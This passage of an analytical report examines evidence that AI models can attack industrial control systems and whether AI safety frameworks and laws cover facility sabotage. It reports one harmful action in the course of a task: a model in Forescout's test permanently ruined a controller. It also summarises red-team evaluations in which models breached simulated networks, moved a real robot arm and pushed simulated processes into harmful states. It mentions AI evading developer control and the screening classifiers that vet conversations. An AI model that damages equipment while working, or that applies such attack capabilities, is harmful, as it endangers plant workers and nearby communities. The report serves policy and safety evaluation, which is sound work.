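Anthropic then gave the institute a later version of the same model. By May it had become the first model to complete Cooling Tower, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. With so few attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. But even one success shows that the model could complete the task, and the institute's earlier conclusion about this model was out of date within weeks.

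The range was easier than a real plant in several ways. The model started with network access, and experts had built in a sequence of weaknesses that led to the goal. AISI acknowledges that its ranges at the time had no active defenders or defensive tools and that models were not penalized for setting off alerts. Cooling Tower is therefore good evidence that a model can sometimes get from an undefended office network into simulated OT and operate there. It is weaker evidence about process knowledge, because AISI scores the attack by steps completed and had arranged those steps in advance.

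The office network that held up Mythos Preview in April is now less of an obstacle. On 1 December 2026 AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network. AISI had built it without planting a route for the attacker and had hardened it with outside help. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A typical run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports just over five hours, which may refer to a single run.

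AISI calls these results "a floor, not a ceiling", because bigger budgets, better supporting software or human guidance could improve them. It also says the test was easier than intended, because an error in the network's set-up gave the models a better starting position, and easier than real life, because the developers' safeguards were off and no security staff were there to respond. The models might therefore do better on the same range with more support, but worse against a company whose staff are watching. Neither Help Net Security nor The Jakarta Post mentions any OT in the test or reports a result for either model on Cooling Tower.

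Another test suggests that AI models still have difficulty staying hidden. The security firm Irregular, which worked with OpenAI on the evaluation, found that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the newer model was no better at avoiding detection, succeeding 52 per cent of the time compared with 51 per cent for its predecessor. It also never succeeded against a fully hardened target. The group behind Triton stayed in Petro Rabigh's networks for months. An intruder that staff might notice about half the time would struggle to do the same if someone at the plant was monitoring for intrusions.

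### Control of real equipment

The US consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton tested AI models on real industrial equipment and published preliminary findings on 6 October 2026. Its laboratory in Virginia imitated a factory. Hundreds of devices, including PLCs from several manufacturers, a motor and a robot arm, were connected to a network divided into zones. The models met all eight objectives the firm set. In one run, a model was acting inside the control zone just over 16 minutes after breaching the outer network. In the last test, a model found the robot arm, took administrative control of it and moved it.

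Help Net Security reports that the people running the models gave them only the boundaries of the network, with no technical documents or guidance on OT. The models recovered from mistakes. One altered the wrong copy of an operators' screen, detected that nothing had changed, and went back to find the right one. The same model found that the supervisory software had open connections to 14 devices, including every PLC it had identified. The model could have sent commands to these controllers while showing the operators false readings, as Stuxnet did at Natanz.

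According to InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026), a person still had to approve every use of a vulnerability and every physical action. This rule limits what the test shows about autonomy, but it would not slow a real attacker much, since the attacker would approve each step. Firewalls and other protections delayed or blocked some actions. In one run, a local setting stopped a model from starting a motor remotely, a simple safeguard that also helps against human intruders.

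Booz Allen did not name the two models it used. It also sells security services, so it benefits if companies find the results alarming. The results are still the strongest published evidence that AI models can take control of physical industrial equipment, but they don't show how well a model would understand a dangerous process. A robot arm moves on command, so an attacker doesn't have to learn any chemistry or defeat a series of protection layers to control it.

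A test by the security firm Forescout had a less impressive result. Jones (2026) reported it on 1 September in *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices*. Forescout had earlier written an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a flaw, for one model of PLC. It then asked Claude to adapt the exploit to a similar PLC from the same manufacturer, and gave Claude the original exploit, the second PLC's software and the device itself.

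Claude succeeded only with a great deal of help from Forescout's researchers, who steered it away from dead ends, supplied missing technical context and switched to a more capable version of the model partway through. The final stage took eight and a half hours of work over several days and cost about $536. Claude then produced two harmless demonstration programs in 12 minutes. When the researchers next asked it to build a tool for lasting remote control, it permanently ruined the controller.

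Forescout concedes that the same researcher could arguably have adapted the exploit faster and more cheaply without AI. This is useful evidence that no model can yet replace an expert on embedded devices. The evidence will date quickly, though, because the more capable version was Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, and Mythos Preview had outperformed it on AISI's office-network range by April. Attackers may not need expertise in embedded devices, since the intruders at American water systems used the controllers' ordinary functions. The test also did not involve process knowledge, because the demonstration programs only sent messages over a network.

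### Process knowledge

Process knowledge includes general engineering, much of it in textbooks, and facts about a particular plant, such as how its vessels connect and which safeguards protect them. A model trained on a large share of published writing has presumably absorbed a lot of the general engineering, but that does not mean it can apply this knowledge to working equipment.

*PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) came closest to testing this. It connected four commercial PLCs to four simulated processes, so the controllers were real but nothing could be damaged. Models from five families tried to push a process into a harmful condition and keep it there. Software that the models could not reach recorded what happened, so a model could not get credit for a success just by claiming one.

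| How far the run got | Runs | Share of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| No valid reading from the controller | 98 | 41% |
| A valid reading, but no change that affected the process | 5 | 2% |
| A change to something that runs the process, but the harmful condition did not last | 62 | 26% |
| The harmful condition lasted for the required time | 75 | 31% |

The runs averaged about half an hour, and at least one succeeded for every combination of controller and process. The first row mostly reflects control of OT, because the models in that row never managed to communicate properly with the device. The last two rows are more informative about process knowledge. Among runs in which a model changed something that mattered, 64 per cent succeeded when the model had a fuller view of the process and 44 per cent when it had a poorer one.

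The difference suggests that the models partly made up for missing knowledge by trial and error. This works well on a simulator, but at a plant each failed attempt is a disturbance that operators may notice or that may set off a trip, as the first version of Triton did.

The researchers also gave each model network access to the controller and some of the knowledge that is hardest to acquire: a description of the process and the harmful condition to aim for. A real saboteur would have to work out which condition was dangerous and which safeguards stood in the way. The simulations were also simplified. The 31 per cent figure is therefore a fair measure of how often models could carry out a sabotage objective that somebody else had defined, on a small process, but it is a poor estimate of how often they could sabotage a refinery.

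In October 2026, the security company Frenos published a study of attack planning by ten AI models, which it did not name. The study was based on 16,980 tests. In 2,520 of them, a model received information about an industrial target and had to put together a complete attack plan.

Press accounts give success rates from 5 to more than 90 per cent for different models, and the headline figure of 90 per cent applies to three of the ten tested. Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* reports that three commercial models succeeded 89.5 to 92.9 per cent of the time. Sabin (2026), in *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems*, reports rates of 17.9 to 31.9 per cent for three others that Frenos also considered to be at the frontier. Among open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, the best foreign one reached 36.2 per cent and the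 best American one 5.2 per cent.

Yeni Şafak links the open-weight models' low scores to differences in safeguards. That is odd because users can usually remove an open-weight model's safeguards, and weaker safeguards should lead to more attack plans. Differences in ability are at least as likely a cause. Refusals might also have lowered some scores, but neither account reports how many there were.

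Frenos says that the models' plans sometimes left out critical steps or assumed access the models did not have, and that the study does not show they could choose a target or carry out an attack without human direction. The company, which sells protection for industrial systems, has not named the models, so nobody else can repeat the comparison. Its co-founder Harry Thomas argues that better supporting software could have raised the scores, which is plausible because Frenos used a fairly simple set-up. The study provides little evidence of what the models know about industrial processes, because Frenos supplied the facts about each target.

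Intruders could in principle learn how a hazardous process works by stealing a company's engineering records and having a model read them. These two steps have happened separately. The group behind Triton studied Petro Rabigh's operating data before it attacked the safety controllers, and the attacker at Monterrey used models to turn stolen data into usable findings during the intrusion. No public account describes anyone combining the two steps to plan damage to a hazardous process. Combining them would be the clearest way for AI to make process knowledge easier for attackers to get, but the result would depend on how complete the stolen records were and whether the model read them correctly.

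According to Help Net Security, Kaspersky's researchers say industrial companies are asking public AI models about their own operational technology problems, and they expect the expertise the models gain to eventually help attackers. This assumes that developers train new models on those conversations, which many promise business customers they won't do. That promise may not cover employees who use personal accounts.

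### Use by defenders

The same abilities help the people who protect plants. AISI notes that defenders have reported significant advances in finding vulnerabilities with recent models. Forescout recommends using AI to sort through security warnings, examine controllers' software and look for exposed equipment, as long as experts check the results. A company can also give a model its complete engineering drawings and hazard studies, which most intruders don't have. The model could then help engineers find the scenarios in which every safeguard depends on a computer, a slow job they now do by hand.

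Defenders gain less from finding flaws in OT than in office software because OT flaws take much longer to fix, as they did after Triton. Testing is also harder. Sabin points out that industrial systems can react badly to unexpected traffic, so even an unsuccessful attack may disrupt them. For the same reason, a company cannot safely let a model probe a running plant. Forescout learned this when its controller was ruined, and it considers a mistake by an authorised AI system a more immediate danger than a model that decides to attack on its own.

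If an intruder can cross a plant's network in 16 minutes, a defence that waits for a person to approve each response may act too late. Forescout suggests that companies decide in advance which responses software may take alone, within set limits and in a form that staff can reverse. Cutting the link between the office network and the plant would often be suitable, but shutting off a controller during a chemical reaction would not, because it could cause the upset the company wanted to prevent.

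### Tests without a safety system

No published account of these tests describes a model trying to defeat an SIS, but two of the tests measured a physical or simulated physical effect.

| Test | What the testers supplied | Physical effect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling Tower | Access to an undefended network with built-in weaknesses | None on real equipment, scored by steps completed |
| Forescout | An exploit for a similar controller, and expert help | None intended, but the controller was ruined |
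| Booz Allen | Network boundaries, and human approval of risky steps | A real robot arm moved |
| Zhou and colleagues | Access to the controller, a description of the process and the harmful condition to aim for | A simulated process stayed in a harmful condition |
| Frenos | Information about the target | None, scored by the quality of plans |

The closest equivalent to an SIS in the Booz Allen laboratory was a protective relay, a device that cuts the power when it detects an electrical fault. A model identified the relay as critical to safety and worked out a possible way to interfere with it. Help Net Security does not report that the model tried to do so. According to InfoCom, the model had instructions to flag risks to safety-critical equipment, but it had to identify the relay as such equipment itself.

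Human researchers at Forescout earlier showed that an attacker could override the safety system of a movable bridge. Forescout says that work took substantial expertise and effort. The 2026 test began with an exploit for the same flaw, but Claude did not attempt a similar attack on a safety system.

The omission matters because an SIS accounts for so much of a plant's protection. In the worked example at the start, an intruder who caused an upset and silenced the alarm still had to get past an SIS and a relief valve that each failed 1 time in 100. Suppose that a model caused the upset in 31 per cent of attempts, the rate Zhou and colleagues measured. The chance of a release would then be

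0.31 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000031,

or about 1 in 32,000 attempts. If the model could also disable the SIS every time, the chance would rise to about 1 in 320. The numbers for the plant are invented, and the 31 per cent comes from simulations far simpler than a chemical works, so neither result is a forecast. But the hundredfold difference between them depends entirely on an ability that no published test has measured.

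Zhou and colleagues' design could be extended to test attacks on safety systems. Its main components are the software that runs the model, a controller connected to a simulated process, and an independent evaluator. Researchers could add a separate safety controller and a simulated relief valve, then record whether each attempt ended in a release, a trip or neither. They could publish the scores without the methods, as Irregular did with the vulnerabilities GPT-6 Astra found. Trips would be worth counting too, because each one stops the process and gives staff a reason to look for an intruder.

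## Facility sabotage in AI safety frameworks

A developer's AI safety framework is its published policy on which dangerous capabilities it looks for, and it largely determines whether the developer ever tests a model against a safety instrumented system (SIS). None of the main developers' frameworks names facility sabotage, and neither do the European and American rules that now require such policies. Most of them cover part of it as a cyberattack. A few also define chemical and nuclear harm broadly enough to include it, but the accompanying thresholds measure only help with making a weapon.

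### OpenAI's categories and thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is meant to prevent "severe harm", which the company defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI tracks three categories of capability most closely: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs strong safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical needs them during development. Nuclear and radiological capability is only a research category, which OpenAI studies but has not given a threshold.

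| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021 | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the production of a biological threat without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Removes obstacles to attacking at scale, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets from a high-level goal |
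| Nuclear and radiological | No threshold | No threshold |

OpenAI says its chemical category covers both creating and using weapons, but the thresholds mention only creation. Its nuclear category covers models that could help someone create a radiological threat, or develop or gain access to a nuclear one undetected. A sabotaged reactor could count as a radiological threat on a generous reading. The clearest reference to facilities is in the cyber category, where OpenAI cites the prospect of attackers "hacking military or industrial systems" as one reason a Critical model would be dangerous.

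OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in 2026 to show how the company complies with Californian and European rules, sets a lower threshold. It covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage in a single incident. The cyber category includes attacks on "critical systems". The chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear category includes "attacks or accidents", and lists the release of dangerous materials alongside their design and acquisition. On an ordinary reading, this covers facility sabotage, such as an intruder making a plant discharge its chlorine.

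The tiers OpenAI uses to rate its models are narrower than that definition. A model moves up the tiers by helping a novice create a known biological or chemical threat, or an expert create a new one. OpenAI's examples for the top tier include a model that handles design, acquisition, production and deployment by itself. A saboteur can skip the first three steps because the plant's owner has already completed them.

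OpenAI sets no nuclear tier, explaining that the expertise needed to build a nuclear weapon is largely classified and that fissile material and specialised equipment are hard to obtain. These are good reasons to think a model would be of limited use to a bomb-maker, but they apply much less to sabotage of a reactor, which already contains its fuel. There, the obstacles to a release are the plant's cooling, shutdown systems and containment.

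In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework as its models approached or crossed thresholds that mostly date from 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. On 27 October, Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) still described the April 2025 version, so the new one had apparently not appeared by then.

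### The first models rated Critical

OpenAI disclosed on 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in its forthcoming model Astra. After further tests, it concluded on 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, that Astra met the threshold, making it the first model OpenAI had placed at that level. OpenAI released Astra two days later with extra safeguards. In October it gave the same rating to GPT-6.1 Terra, which costs a tenth as much per token, the unit of text used for pricing.

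OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the tests behind the rating. In the most demanding ones, OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal and standard research tools but no hints. Astra found previously unknown flaws in a widely used web browser and took 29 hours to break out of its protections. The build it had attacked turned out to lack some of the browser's normal defences, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It also gained full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

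Irregular found that Astra never succeeded against a fully hardened target. This is consistent with these results because the testers chose different targets, but the difference shows that the rating depends partly on OpenAI's judgement about which systems count as hardened and critical.

OpenAI has measured that threshold mainly on browsers, operating systems and other common software. The system card does not describe any of its capability tests as an attack on an industrial control system. In one test relevant to controllers, however, Astra had to work out how compiled programs, including firmware (the software built into a device), functioned without seeing their source code. The makers of Triton must have done similar work on the Triconex controller. Astra solved 99.2 per cent of the challenges within four attempts, compared with 68.7 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

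When designing safeguards, OpenAI considers three catastrophic cyber scenarios: disruption of industrial control systems, operational technology (OT) or other critical infrastructure; a self-spreading attack on common software; and a multibillion-dollar intrusion into the financial system. For each scenario, the company assesses whether Astra makes it easier to find flaws, exploit them reliably, link the steps of an attack and keep an intrusion going, but these hacking skills do not include knowledge of industrial processes.

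The system card's chemical assessment gives even less information about sabotage. OpenAI rates biological and chemical capability together and uses biology tests for both, because it considers biological threats potentially more severe. OpenAI treated Astra as High based on four tests of laboratory skill. One consists of 322 questions about virology experiments that have gone wrong, and two others concern errors in laboratory procedures. For the Critical threshold, Astra had to predict, for example, how well newly discovered bat coronaviruses would enter the cells of various mammals. It fell short on all four current Critical tests.

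These tests may be a fair proxy for a model's ability to help with a biological weapon. They are a weaker proxy for help with chemical weapons, and they barely measure a model's knowledge of how refineries work.

### How other developers draw the lines

The version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect in February 2026 has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, make or obtain such weapons and deploy them with catastrophic results. It reaches the higher one if it can help a better-resourced group cause damage far beyond that of past catastrophes such as COVID-19. Earlier versions also covered nuclear and radiological weapons. The policy has no formal cyber threshold, although Anthropic tests its models' hacking skills and reports the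 results. The policy does discuss sabotage, but uses the term for an AI system misusing its own access in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework covers help with developing, preparing or carrying out a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack. "Carrying out" is broad enough to include causing a release from a plant. A model crosses the threshold if, in a set of reference scenarios, it helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale". The framework does not describe these scenarios, which could include a sabotaged plant. The cyber threshold uses the same measure of harm for high-impact cyberattacks.

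Other companies published frameworks in 2025 with different wording. Microsoft tracks whether a model could help with highly disruptive or destructive cyberattacks, including on critical infrastructure. Amazon's cyber threshold concerns a moderately skilled attacker who uses a model to find valuable new flaws and exploit them automatically, whatever the target. Meta lists outcomes it wants to prevent, such as the automated takeover of a well-protected corporate network, but none of its cyber outcomes involves physical damage.

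xAI's framework comes closest to naming facility sabotage. The company said it was particularly concerned with requests that could contribute to more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, either from weapons of mass destruction or from "cyberterrorist attacks on critical infrastructure". It is the only one of the developers' frameworks that attaches a number of deaths specifically to a cyberattack on infrastructure. A waterworks or power station would clearly count as critical infrastructure, but a private chemical plant might not, depending on how xAI defines the term.

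### European and American law

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. It requires them to assess four specified risks, including cyber offence and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* takes its definitions almost word for word from the Code, including the references to accidents and to the release of materials. The Code gives critical infrastructure as an example of a critical system, and it sets no minimum number of deaths.

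The AI Act is more direct. One of its recitals, which explain the law but are not binding on their own, lists the capacity to control physical systems and interfere with critical infrastructure among the risks of advanced models. The authorities could therefore reasonably ask a developer how it had assessed sabotage. Under the Code, a developer must also report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days of learning that its model was involved.

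California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. It defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

- provide expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
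- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

If a person used a model to plan an intrusion into a chemical plant, directed the attack at every stage and caused a release that killed 60 people, SB 53's cyberattack provision would not apply, because a human was in charge. The weapons provision would apply only if the release counted as the release of a chemical weapon. There is a good argument that it would under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and California's penal code includes the intentional release of industrial agents as a weapon in its definition of a weapon of mass destruction. But SB 53 does not define a chemical weapon, so a developer could defend leaving this case out of its framework. SB 53 also excludes information that is publicly available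 in much the same form, which would cover a great deal of textbook process engineering.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The legislature originally set its threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, but later amendments largely aligned the law with California's and adopted the same threshold of more than 50 people.

The choice of threshold affects which releases would count. Bhopal would exceed every threshold. Graniteville, with nine deaths, would fall far below the Preparedness Framework's threshold and below the 50 deaths in OpenAI's newer document, but it could reach California's if enough of the 75 people admitted to hospital counted as seriously injured. The Three Mile Island accident caused no immediate deaths, but the clean-up cost about $1 billion, so a successful attack on a reactor could approach a financial threshold even if the containment held.

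| Document | Harm threshold | Closest wording | Facility sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (2025) | Thousands dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Hacking industrial systems | By implication under cyber |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (2026) | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion | Attacks on critical systems, release of dangerous materials | By implication under cyber and in the chemical and nuclear definition, but not in the tiers |
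| Anthropic (2026) | No number | Making or obtaining chemical weapons and deploying them | Absent |
| Google DeepMind (2025) | "Severe scale" | Carrying out an attack, high-impact cyberattacks | By implication under both |
| Microsoft (2025) | No number | Destructive cyberattacks on critical infrastructure | By implication under cyber |
| Amazon (2025) | No number | Finding and exploiting valuable flaws | By implication under cyber, but only the intrusion |
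| Meta (2025) | No number | Takeover of a corporate network | Absent |
| xAI (2025) | More than 100 deaths or $1 billion | Cyberterrorist attacks on critical infrastructure | By implication under cyber, and nearly named |
| EU Code of Practice (2025) | No number | Attacks on critical infrastructure, release of dangerous materials | By implication under both |
| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | More than 50 dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion | Release of a chemical weapon, cyberattack without human oversight | By implication in some cases, but doubtful when a person directs the attack |

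### What the tests cover at each step

Defining facility sabotage in a framework has little effect unless someone tests for what the definition describes. Published tests cover the first steps of an attack through a network much better than the last steps.

| Step | Closest published tests | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Office intrusion | Irregular's attack scenarios, AISI's simulated company networks | Security staff who notice and respond |
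| OT access | AISI's Cooling Tower, Booz Allen's laboratory | A hazardous process behind the controls |
| Defeat of a safety system | None | The whole step |
| Process knowledge | The simulated processes of Zhou and colleagues, in part | Working out which condition is dangerous and what would prevent it |
| Physical consequence | The same simulations | Relief valves, containment and the people nearby |

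Developers' system cards deal mostly with the first row. Astra succeeded at least once in nine out of ten of Irregular's long attack scenarios, and its average success rate was 59 per cent, 32 percentage points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview is an exception because it mentions a simulated OT environment, which the model failed to complete. Within weeks, a later version overcame this limit on AISI's Cooling Tower.

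The system card doesn't show how Astra would perform in the second row, although OT disruption is one of OpenAI's three catastrophic scenarios. OpenAI may have tested this privately. It keeps some details of its safeguards out of public documents because they could help attackers, which is a fair reason to withhold methods but a weaker reason to withhold whether a test took place.

### Whether the cyber thresholds are enough

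Defenders of the present arrangement can point out that an outsider has to break into a plant's computers before sabotaging it. A model that could get into a well-defended plant and cause a release, given only that goal, would meet OpenAI's Critical definition whatever the plant made. The resulting safeguards protect banks, hospitals and refineries alike. A developer that wrote a separate category for every kind of target would have an unmanageable list, and its staff would spend time on overlapping assessments instead of on stronger safeguards.

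This argument is strongest for a model like Astra. OpenAI already restricts Astra's most advanced hacking abilities, and it assesses the risk of whole campaigns because a user can split a harmful project into pieces that look harmless. Adding a sabotage category might not change how OpenAI released the model.

But the cyber thresholds are defined by well-protected targets and unknown flaws, while the people who attacked American water systems in 2026 chose poorly protected targets and didn't need unknown flaws. Against sites like these, a model with mediocre hacking skills and a good understanding of the industrial process could be more dangerous than one with excellent hacking skills and no engineering knowledge, yet the first model might never reach a cyber threshold.

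Insider attacks, such as Vitek Boden's in Maroochy Shire, are an even clearer gap in these frameworks. A disgruntled employee at a chemical plant might have a valid password but only a partial understanding of the process. If a model supplied the missing engineering knowledge, neither cyber tests nor tests of weapons knowledge would measure its contribution, because the employee would not need to hack into the plant or make a weapon.

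Safeguards could have the same blind spot as the tests. OpenAI screens conversations with Astra in two stages. A fast classifier first checks whether the subject is biological, chemical or cyber, and a second model then judges whether flagged replies are dangerous. Both stages might classify a question about how a particular reaction could run out of control as ordinary engineering, which it usually would be. Thousands of engineers ask such questions to prevent accidents, so a safeguard that blocked every question of this kind would do more harm than good.

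That difficulty is also a reason to keep weapons categories narrow. Experts can list dangerous pathogens and nerve agents, and few people outside specialised laboratories need help making them, but toxic industrial chemicals are widely used. If the chemical category covered anything that might contribute to a release, it would include advice on sizing a relief valve, and the public would learn little from a rating of High.

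Sabotage may still warrant a test. OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk meets five criteria, which it developed partly from Meta's framework. Facility sabotage meets some of these criteria better than others.

| Criterion | Facility sabotage |
|---|---|
| Plausible: a causal path to severe harm | Yes in principle, since intruders reached a plant's safety controllers in 2017 |
| Measurable: tests can track the capability | Partly, because simulations exist but none includes a safety system |
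| Severe: thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars | Possible at a few sites, though most releases would fall far short |
| Net new: not achievable by that attacker, or at that cost, with the tools of 2021 | Unknown, because a state could attempt it without AI and nobody has shown that a small group could now succeed |
| Instantaneous or irremediable harm | Yes for a toxic cloud, and often for radioactive contamination |

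On this evidence, OpenAI could justify leaving facility sabotage out of its tracked categories. It would be harder to justify leaving it out of the research categories, which OpenAI created for dangers that need better threat models and measurements. Nuclear and radiological capability is already a research category, and OpenAI could extend it to attacks on reactors and fuel stores without changing any threshold.

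Adding a dedicated test for facility sabotage to the cyber category would be an even smaller change. OpenAI already names industrial disruption as a catastrophic scenario, so the test would fill a gap in its current policy without duplicating other work. It would also avoid blurring the definition of a chemical weapon, and OpenAI could wait for results before deciding whether to create a separate category. The same approach would suit Microsoft and Google DeepMind, whose cyber definitions are also broad. It would be less useful for Anthropic, which has no formal cyber threshold that the test could inform.

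The main weakness of this compromise is that a test that starts with an intrusion will not measure how much a model helps an insider, who already has access. Testers would need to start some attempts with access already in place, as Zhou and colleagues did when they gave models a connection to the controller.

### Evidence that would decide it

To check whether sabotage needs its own category, testers could rank a range of models by hacking ability and again by ability to cause a release at a simulated plant. If the two rankings closely matched, a separate category would add little, because the cyber score would already predict the danger. If some models with modest cyber scores did well at sabotage, or some with high scores did badly, testers would need to measure the two abilities separately.

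A controlled trial with human participants would measure uplift more directly. Researchers could recruit hackers with no process knowledge and process engineers with no hacking experience, give half of each group a model, and ask everyone to attack a simulated plant that has an independent SIS. If the engineers improved a lot with the model, that would suggest it supplies hacking skill, which cyber thresholds already cover. If the hackers improved a lot in the stages after the intrusion, that would suggest it supplies process knowledge, which those thresholds do not cover. If neither group improved much, developers could keep their current categories for now.

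Such a trial would need enough attempts to rule out all but a low success rate. If nobody defeats the safety system in 30 attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as about 10 per cent. This follows from a common rule that divides three by the number of attempts to get a 95 per cent upper limit. After 300 failures, the limit falls to about 1 per cent. Recruiting 300 skilled people would be very expensive, but running a model 300 times is feasible, and Zhou and colleagues made 240 runs.

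Testers should score defeating a safety system separately from causing a simulated release, because mechanical protections might still prevent the release. Casualty estimates would be a poor basis for a capability threshold because they vary widely with assumptions about weather and shelter.

Developers could also check their safeguards without building a simulated plant. Process safety engineers could write two sets of questions, one typical of accident prevention and the other of somebody looking for a way to cause a release, and count how many of each a model answers. In a similar test by the research group SecureBio using biology requests, Astra refused 82.9 per cent of those SecureBio thought it should refuse and answered 95.3 per cent of the harmless ones. If the two sets of plant questions were almost indistinguishable, refusals would be the wrong safeguard, and developers would have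 to rely more on monitoring accounts or checking who their users are.

OpenAI's access programme for security professionals suggests that vetting users can work for hacking requests. Astra completed 2.4 per cent of requests for demonstration exploits under ordinary safeguards and 92 per cent for approved users. A similar programme could serve plant engineers, but many more people need ordinary engineering help than need exploits, so a developer would probably have to limit the programme to the most hazardous subjects.

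The most persuasive evidence may come from investigations of real intrusions. If investigators recovered records like those from Monterrey after an attack on a chemical plant, they could tell whether a model had only written the scripts or had also interpreted stolen engineering drawings and identified a protection layer to disable. A confirmed case of the latter would be a strong reason to create a separate category, even if the plant shut down automatically and nothing escaped.

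Until then, developers could at least state what they have concluded. OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it hopes to build up to safety cases, structured arguments about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. Its early guidelines cover model training, but a developer could apply the same method to industrial sabotage. It would have to set out which attack steps its model can perform, which it has tested and which safeguards cover the rest. Operators of hazardous plants already do much the same for every major upset they can foresee.
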